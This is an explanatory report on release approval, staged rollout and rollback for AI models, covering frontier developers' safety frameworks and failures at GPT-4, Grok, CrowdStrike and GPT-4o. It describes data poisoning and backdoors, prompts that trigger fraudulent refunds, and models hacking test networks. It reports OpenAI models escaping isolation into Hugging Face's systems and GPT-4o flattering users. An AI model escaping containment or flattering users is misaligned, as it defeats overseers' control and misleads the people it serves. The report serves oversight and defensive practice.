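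Testers should assess the safeguard together with the model. Suppose the bank wants to release the version that let through 60 of 200 disguised payments, with a manual check on payments that look similar. Testers run the 60 payments again, and staff stop 40 of them. The attack success rate for the model and the check together is 20 in 200, or 10%, the same as the old model's.

The check also delays 300 honest payments a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes 25 hours of work every day. If staff fall behind and start approving payments without reading them, the 10% figure will no longer be accurate. Sign-off should therefore depend on the length of the queue, which software can monitor.

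The risk acceptance records what is left. For this release, it might contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the approved manifest |
| Weakness | Changing the amount and time gets 60 of 200 fraudulent payments past the model |
| Safeguard | Manual check, which reduces this to 20 of 200 |
| Expected loss | $50,000 a week, at 1,000 attempts averaging $500 |
| Owner | Head of card payments |
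| Repair | Retrain with disguised payments in the data by 30 June |
| Expiry | 14 July |
| Ends early if | The queue exceeds one day's work, or losses exceed $75,000 in a week |

The expiry date makes the owner reconsider the exception only if renewal takes some effort. If one email is enough to renew it, a two-month exception can easily last three years. The bank could require new test results for every renewal and a more senior signature from the second renewal onwards.

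People outside the company may also need to know about the weakness. ETSI requires developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and requires operators to pass this information on to users.

### Limiting the damage of a wrong approval

Some bad models will pass the tests, so the bank should limit what a new model can do at first. In shadow running, the new model scores live payments while the old one still makes the decisions. At five million payments a week, one day gives about 700,000 comparisons. If the two versions give different results on 0.2% of them, investigators have about 1,400 payments to sample from.

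Shadow running shows how the new model would have handled the payments people actually made, but not how thieves will respond once it starts making decisions. It will also miss a backdoor unless someone uses the trigger during the run. The shop's shadow assistant needs imitation tools, because otherwise it and the live assistant will both issue the same refund.

The bank can then use the new model to decide 1% of payments. A fault that would cost $100,000 a day at full scale would then cost about $1,000. The bank should choose the 1% by card, because if it chose by payment, a thief who retried a purchase 100 times on one stolen card would have a 63% chance of reaching the weaker model at least once.

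A small release like this mainly reveals obvious faults. One per cent of a day's payments is about 7,000, and if one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, only about seven of them are fraud. That is too few to show whether the model has begun to miss twice as much fraud. Disputes may also take weeks to arrive, so the bank needs faster signals, such as the share of payments that the model blocks and customers' replies to its text messages. ETSI requires operators to log what the system and its users do but only recommends analysing the logs, although the bank can't use them to decide on a rollback unless someone reads them.

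The bank should decide in advance which readings trigger a rollback and who can order one outside working hours. ETSI also requires organisations to test their recovery plans. A test may show that the old model takes hours to load or needs a data field that no longer exists. If a bad model is costing $100,000 a day, a six-hour rollback adds $25,000 to the loss, while a 15-minute one adds about $1,000.

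### When going back or waiting is more dangerous

Rollback only helps if the old version is safe. Suppose the shop moves its assistant to a new model because someone has published a prompt that makes the old one issue fraudulent refunds. Two days later, the new assistant starts giving customers other people's delivery dates. Restoring the old version would fix this problem but make the refund fraud possible again.

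The shop needs a third option, such as keeping the new model but disconnecting it from delivery records, or restoring the old model without the refund tool. The bank could keep a set of fixed rules, written by its fraud investigators, to use if it suspects that every recent model has learned from poisoned data. The rules would catch less fraud than a model trained on clean data, but a fraud ring couldn't change them by poisoning the data. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state", which isn't always the previous version.

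Waiting for a full review can also be riskier than releasing early when the new version fixes a security hole. Suppose thieves are stealing $30,000 a day through a weakness in the current fraud model. The attack tests on the corrected version will take three days, so waiting for them will cost $90,000. The bank estimates a 5% chance that the corrected version has a serious fault that would cost $500,000 before a rollback. The expected loss from releasing now is therefore $25,000, so the bank should release the fix and finish the tests afterwards. Waiting would be better only if the chance of such a fault were above 18%.

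KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC similarly wants IT teams to install security fixes for ordinary software within hours. An emergency release should contain only the fix, so that teams don't abuse the faster route. If the model team has also added a new data source, that change should wait for the usual review.

### Why approvals should expire

Attackers' tools keep improving after a model is approved, even if the model itself doesn't change. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a much better defended network with no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

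Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The formula for clean tests also applies when every run succeeds, so 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

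Those conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. But AISI considers the results a lower bound on what the models can do.

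A different set of tests also showed rapid progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In response to AISI's results, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress is changing "the risk calculus for all organisations". According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. However, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had issued fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

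The danger for the bank is relying on outdated assumptions. Suppose the CISO approved the fraud model's change plan in January, believing that an intruder would need weeks of skilled work to reach the training data. By December that belief is doubtful, even though the plan hasn't changed. If easier break-ins raised the share of poisoned training runs from 1% to 5%, the chance of releasing a poisoned model in a given year would rise from 10% to 41%.

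The approval should therefore have an expiry date, and should end sooner after events such as a published attack on a similar model or an official warning like the NCSC's. The new review can concentrate on what has changed outside the model, by running current attacks against it and checking the old assumptions about attackers' costs. AISI did something similar when it used AI models to search its own cloud systems for configuration mistakes. It found some, and plans to repeat the search as models improve.

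An expired approval shouldn't automatically switch off a live fraud model, since the bank would be worse off with no fraud model than with one whose review is overdue. This can still happen by accident if the serving system checks the approval date only when it loads a model. An expired model could then run for weeks and fail to restart after a power cut. The bank should warn the signatory a month before the approval expires and allow one short extension, with a written reason.

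## How frontier developers approve a release

The shop can review its own prompt and tools, but its supplier has already approved the underlying language model. The frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy on how they approve models, and these policies are mainly about catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. An assistant that tells strangers where the shop's customers live would fall far below that threshold, so the supplier's approval is weak evidence about the shop's main worry.

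### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model rated High would significantly increase an existing danger, for instance by helping people with only basic technical training to create a known biological threat. A model rated Critical could create a new kind of danger.

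A release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first, such as attacks by human experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk.
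4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's arrangement most resembles the one of the bank's four options in which a business owner accepts the risk after taking advice. The Safety Advisory Group has no veto, and OpenAI states explicitly that it cannot "filibuster". The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, and can decide without it.

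That arrangement suits the bank's dispute over disguised payments because the head of card payments is accountable for the losses. It suits a frontier developer less well, since most victims of a biological attack would have no connection to OpenAI. The board committee is meant to make up for this. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, they required its directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, the committee can require safeguards and halt a release. OpenAI has not published the contract terms that define which decisions this covers.

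### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the missing veto

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model. Before going ahead, they must share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, allows the general release of a model that has reached a listed level of dangerous capability only if an internal review body finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Both companies revise their policies often, so the division of powers may have changed since.

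None of these policies gives a CISO a formal veto over a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't mention the role. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and Europe, mentions the CISO only as one of those who may propose changes to the document. The others are the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership. The legal department runs the amendment process, and material changes go before the board committee and the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

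The security team has more power over work in progress. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the company's monitors detect that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This resembles the arrangement suggested for the bank, where the head of card payments approves the fraud model but the CISO can pause it during an attack.

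### Safe to release, and safe from theft

The frameworks combine two questions that need different evidence: whether the model, with its safeguards, is safe to offer to users, and whether the company can stop someone from stealing the weights.

Theft matters because most release safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can fine-tune it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't ban the thief's account or roll back the stolen copy. A model could therefore be safe enough to release through OpenAI's own service and still be dangerous if its weights leaked.

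The Preparedness Framework sets separate requirements for the two questions. The table shows the guidelines for a model rated High.

| Capability | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against the model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Required | Required before outside release | None listed |
| Hacking | Required | Required for outside release | Required for large-scale internal use |
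| Speeding up AI research | Required | None listed | None listed |

Security controls are the only requirement common to all three rows. They are a condition of having the model as well as releasing it, so they apply during development, when the weights can already be stolen.

The security function largely determines how well a model is protected from theft. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, monitors them continuously, logs access and may require several people to approve it. Outside auditors check parts of the security programme. The security function has less influence over the assessment of whether a model would help someone make a weapon, because biologists and safety researchers are better able to judge that. Its influence over hacking risks is somewhere in between, because security staff understand the attacks but the chief executive still decides whether to offer the capability to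 customers.

If a CISO reports that the controls for a High model are not in place, the Safety Advisory Group has a strong reason to recommend delay. This may work much like a veto in practice, but the chief executive can overrule the recommendation. Whether the controls meet the standard is also partly a matter of judgement, because OpenAI lists good practices, such as limiting access and testing its defences, without specifying how capable an attacker they must withstand. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends a security level for each threshold, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND that ranks defences by the attackers they could resist.

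Weight security aims to prevent the theft of a model's weights. Since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI's security staff have had to put much more effort into containing the models themselves. The two tasks share tools, such as network barriers, but a company can succeed at one and fail at the other.

### How OpenAI treats updates

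The Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release to outsiders. It also covers changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if the change means that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. An incremental update is covered only if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability. If it is unclear whether a model is covered, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

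OpenAI adds that a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures. That is reasonable for catastrophic capabilities, which a small update is unlikely to create. It is less reassuring for everyday safeguards, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals without making it more capable.

The Frontier Governance Framework provides for lighter evaluations between full assessments. The release of an updated model or a suspected change in the model's risks can prompt one. Staff use the results to decide whether the model needs more safeguards or a new version of its Model Report, the document that records its risk assessment. But OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run these evaluations, so an update could go out without one, and the shop still needs its own tests.

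OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the Model Reports of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's rules.

The first test is well designed because it compares the model with the last report rather than the previous version, so small changes can't add up unnoticed. The second exception is weaker because a company that releases a new model every few weeks could rely on it often, while customers who pinned the older version kept using it under an outdated report.

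For models covered by the EU AI Act, some events can require an update sooner. OpenAI commits to a new risk assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its original basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a riskier way of connecting the model to OpenAI's systems, and a serious incident. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, much as the bank's risk acceptance lists the events that end it early.

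### A review before staff use

In November 2026 OpenAI set out a rule that adds a safety review well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

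| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees' ordinary work, outside isolation | Alignment, misuse filters and monitoring |
| Outside release | Individuals and organisations | Alignment, misuse filters and later investigation |

Alignment here means that the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI relies less on alignment during research, when the model's training is unfinished and its behaviour uncertain. At that stage, it trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

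Staff use starts small, like the bank's trial on 1% of payments, but the gate before it matters because staff use may give the model access to some of the company's most sensitive systems. A Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes a model in staff use as having access to the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure.

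Before staff can use a new model, OpenAI tests whether it follows its developers' intentions and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Some of these tests recreate past sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model would behave. The same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that apply to public use must also be in place. Before outside release, the company runs more safety tests and examines the alerts from staff use. Outside parties also test its most capable models.

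In 2026, OpenAI paused access to a model after staff use exposed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff use can therefore inform the later release decision, but only if someone watches the model closely and can stop it.

It is less clear who approves each move from one stage to the next. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage and that the board committee oversees them. Because "may check" could allow a model to advance without the group's involvement, an organisation that copies the rule should name one approver for each move.

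OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation during training, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. OpenAI describes turning these documents into full safety cases as an aspiration. Each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, so the arguments can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power plants.

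### When somebody has said no

There is some evidence that OpenAI's board committee sometimes refuses a release, which suggests that its approval is more than a formality. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said that its requests for information or data before the final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted the committee when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain welcomed the testimony but pointed out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee intervened. The two delays also can't show how strict the committee is without the total number of releases it reviewed.

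OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra and other models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes. The company says that demanding stronger evidence slows releases but gives it more confidence in them.

Some of the pauses affected training instead of release. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

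The Preparedness Framework's own stopping rule is stricter. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had become the first model to reach Critical capability, in hacking. Not For Private Gain objected that the company had restarted its largest training run on 28 August without adding those standards to the framework, and was improvising safeguards. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework, and had already imposed its strictest security requirements on work with Astra. Under the framework, though, OpenAI was meant to settle the standards before it needed them, and it had not done so.

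In its most recent pause, Anthropic stopped general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, though Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. The release pause is close to a conditional refusal, because Anthropic named the weakness it has to repair. But as with OpenAI's pauses, the company that imposed it will also decide when to lift it.

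### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statute also requires the framework to cover how they protect unreleased weights and how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

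The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models produce a safety and security framework and model reports. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for the company's compliance, and the subsidiary's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes.

The Frontier Governance Framework is OpenAI's response to both. It covers a broader range of harm than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also adds manipulation of the public and loss of control over a model to the risks.

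The new framework is weaker in other respects. Not For Private Gain notes that it omits the Preparedness Framework's instruction to stop development at Critical capability and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. It also applies mainly to models released outside the company. Under SB 53, a company can face penalties for breaking its published framework, and because the company writes that framework itself, it has a reason to promise less. OpenAI (2026) replies that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

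### Assessors and auditors

In November 2026 OpenAI began giving staff from four outside organisations access to some of its internal work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They assess whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and how well the company's safeguards and monitoring work. OpenAI has protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic has announced a similar programme.

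Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

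These limits matter because an assessor needs to learn about problems the company hasn't thought to disclose. Narrow access can still produce useful information. NPR mentions a recent outside report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development, which raised concern well beyond the company.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

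Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards are settled.

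### Do the companies still judge themselves?

Critics of OpenAI have good grounds for saying that it does. The company writes its own thresholds, and its leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and makes the final decision. The main internal check is the board committee, whose members are part-time directors, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any dedicated staff for overseeing the company. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who did not sit on the company's board. The other directors who might halt a release were also responsible for the business that would lose money from the delay.

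The companies can reply that outsiders often lack the knowledge and access to make these decisions, and that their own recent pauses show they are willing to accept delays. OpenAI also says it wants more outside control. It supports mandatory national safety rules and two California bills that would set standards for AI auditors and create a system of independent safety assessments. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release.

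Under OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, the chief executive could approve a model even if an embedded assessor had written a critical report, the Safety Advisory Group had recommended against release and the CISO had objected. Within the company, only the board could then stop the release.

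## Where gates have failed in practice

A board can only stop a release it knows about. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without safety approval. Companies seldom explain such failures, so most known cases come from leaks, court testimony and a few unusually frank company reports.

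### Skipped: GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the process for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. According to Microsoft, a model that crosses a capability threshold the two companies defined needs a review before its first release or downstream deployment, and GPT-4 went through this process.

In a letter to Altman, US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) wrote that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India in 2022, before the board approved it, in a new version of its Bing search engine. Microsoft at first denied this, then reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee and the press raised the matter. The letter relies on reporting by the New York Times.

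OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to a later New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The New Yorker based its account on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

None of this is a first-hand account from either company. The closest to one is a statement Microsoft gave in early 2023, quoted in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*, that it had begun testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India in late 2020. That could be true whether or not Microsoft also tested GPT-4 there two years later. The reported reversal is better evidence, since Microsoft had little reason to admit to a test that never happened.

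If these reports are right, the weak point was enforcement. Microsoft had the model and ran the search engine, so it could give users GPT-4 without the board's agreement. OpenAI could object but apparently could not prevent the test. A gate shared by two companies needs a technical control that neither can release alone, such as a serving system that loads a model only if both have signed the approval. Microsoft's engineers would still control the servers, so OpenAI would also want a contract that penalized bypassing the check.

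The word "test" may have contributed too. Someone in a hurry could argue that a trial in one country is neither a release nor a deployment. The bank can avoid this argument by requiring a signature for any model whose output can affect a real customer, whatever the team calls the exercise.

It is unclear what the two companies changed afterwards. In August 2024, Warren and Trahan were still asking OpenAI whether it had changed its process, which products had bypassed that process, who held a veto, and who could overrule a veto.

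### Disputed: GPT-4 Turbo

The second case concerns whether a model needed the board's review at all. In sworn testimony heard in court in May 2026, during the trial between Musk and Altman, former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. A lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, and she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

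Murati then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, according to a Verge report reproduced by TechYes (2026). Kwon's account did not match Altman's, and Murati made sure the model went through the board anyway (AI Directory, *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*).

The Decoder, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sam Altman gave OpenAI's board incorrect information during the launch of a model, apparently GPT-4 Turbo (*Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts shortly before the crisis at OpenAI*).

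Murati testified under oath, but she now runs a competing AI company, as does Musk, who brought the case. Two people can also leave a conversation about legal advice with different understandings of what the lawyers said. It was reasonable to ask a lawyer whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a new review, since it was a faster, cheaper successor to a model the board had already reviewed.

In Murati's account, the gate worked because she checked. A process that depends on one executive's suspicion can easily fail. An easy remedy is for whoever can grant an exemption to put it in writing and send it directly to the people who run the gate. If the head of card payments tells the bank's CISO that legal has cleared a release, the CISO should ask legal for the document.

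OpenAI's directors had a similar problem with second-hand information. In winter 2022, Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Directors who received the safety board's decisions directly would have noticed the discrepancy.

Outsiders are in an even weaker position, because they can't tell whether an unpublished risk assessment was ever done. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint made in September 2026 by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group said that OpenAI had released its latest Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. This doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped the assessments. The present process can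 at least lead to a refusal, as it did that month for GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Changed outside the gate: Grok's prompt

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. In 2025, xAI had a code review process for changes to Grok's system prompt. On paper, this was stricter than the ETSI standard, which only recommends logging such changes.

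At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt without going through xAI's review. The new wording directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and the chatbot began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout*, that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". It did not name the person or explain how they bypassed the review.

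A review process existed, but the live prompt could be changed without going through it. The signed manifest that protects the bank's model files would also work for a prompt, but the service would have to check it each time it picks up a new prompt, which may happen many times between restarts.

xAI promised extra measures to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) also reports. It also said it would set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, and it began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-hosting site GitHub so that the public could comment on each change. Publication is a good idea, but it protects users only if the published prompt is the one in service. A person who can change the live version without a review can probably do so without updating the public copy.

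xAI's record gives reason to doubt promises of this kind. The company had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February 2025, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Any steps it took afterwards did not prevent the same kind of failure three months later. In July, with the prompts now public, xAI had to reverse further changes after Grok gave racist answers.

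### Lighter checks for data than for code: CrowdStrike

The best-documented case involves ordinary security software, CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, which runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of an attack. The company updated the sensor in two ways, with very different gates. The table draws on CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

| | Sensor releases | Content updates |
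|---|---|---|
| What they contain | Code and AI models | Data telling the sensor which behaviour to look for |
| Checks before release | Automated and manual tests | An automatic validator, plus a stress test for each new type of content |
| Rollout | CrowdStrike's own computers, then early adopters, then everyone | No stages |
| Customer's control | Can stay one or two versions behind | Little |

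CrowdStrike used the lighter gate for content updates so that it could respond as quickly as attackers change their methods. In its documents, the company stresses that these updates are configuration data, not code.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor that could read a new type of content. The definition for this type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed the mismatch because all 12 fixed cases in the automated tests used a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so the tests never made the sensor read the missing one.

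The new type passed a stress test on 5 March. CrowdStrike released one update that day and three more in April. All four worked because, like the test, they used the wildcard.

On 19 July, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more updates. One required the sensor to compare the 21st value against a specific criterion. The validator passed the update on the assumption that the value would be there. When the sensor tried to read it, Windows crashed. More than 8 million computers went into a restart loop, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

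CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. About 99% of the usual number of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later. A rollback plan has to cover the possibility that an update disables the machines that need the old version restored.

CrowdStrike lists its earlier successes among the reasons it trusted the July update. Four successes would have been weak evidence even if the updates had been random samples, because by the formula for clean tests they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. The four updates were also alike in the one respect that mattered. The bank's 30 uneventful Mondays may be equally weak evidence about a Monday when the data contains something new.

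CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check that a value exists before reading it. It now tests every content update individually, including with specific values in every field, and releases updates in stages, starting with a small group of computers. Customers can choose when and where to install them. The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

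Staged release would probably have helped most, and it wouldn't have required anyone to think of the 21st field. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the affected computers first, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million, and the fault was too obvious to miss.

CrowdStrike's AI models went through the stricter gate, so this was not an AI failure. But many organisations also review code more strictly than everything else. A bank makes the same mistake if it reviews every change to its training code but approves the new weights without review. So does a shop that reviews its assistant's tools but lets anybody edit the documents the assistant reads.

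### Passed, with the wrong result: GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Nobody bypassed the gate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check before a release:

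- Automated tests of abilities such as maths and coding, and of the model's personality and general usefulness.
- Hands-on sessions with experienced staff, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks".
- Safety tests, which could block a release and dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.
- A trial with a small number of users, in which OpenAI compares their ratings and behaviour with those for the old version.

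The automated results generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally but had no test for it in the release process. It released the model on the basis of the positive results despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

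The measurements were less independent of the training than they looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks this signal favoured agreeable answers and, together with other changes that had looked beneficial separately, weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial then measured much the same thing as the ratings, which was whether users liked the answers, so a model that had learned to flatter them would do well in the trial because of that flaw.

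The bank would make the same mistake if it measured accuracy against the customer confirmations that a fraud ring had used to poison the model, because the poisoned model would score very well. The test needs labels that the ring can't influence, such as frauds that investigators have confirmed.

The testers' doubts alone were weak grounds for stopping the launch, because they rested on a feeling about tone and several testers were worried about something other than sycophancy. A company that stops for every such feeling will release very little. OpenAI would have done better to ask the doubters for examples and turn them into a test. It could have written 200 messages in which a user proposes something rash, sent each one to the old and new versions, and counted how often each version agreed. At five cents a conversation, the 400 conversations would have cost $20 and taken perhaps a day.

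OpenAI handled the recovery better than the approval. By Sunday, 27 April, it could see something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night, which reduced the worst of the behaviour, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours. At xAI, somebody misused the same ability to edit a system prompt quickly, so a good control has to allow emergency edits while recording who made them and why.

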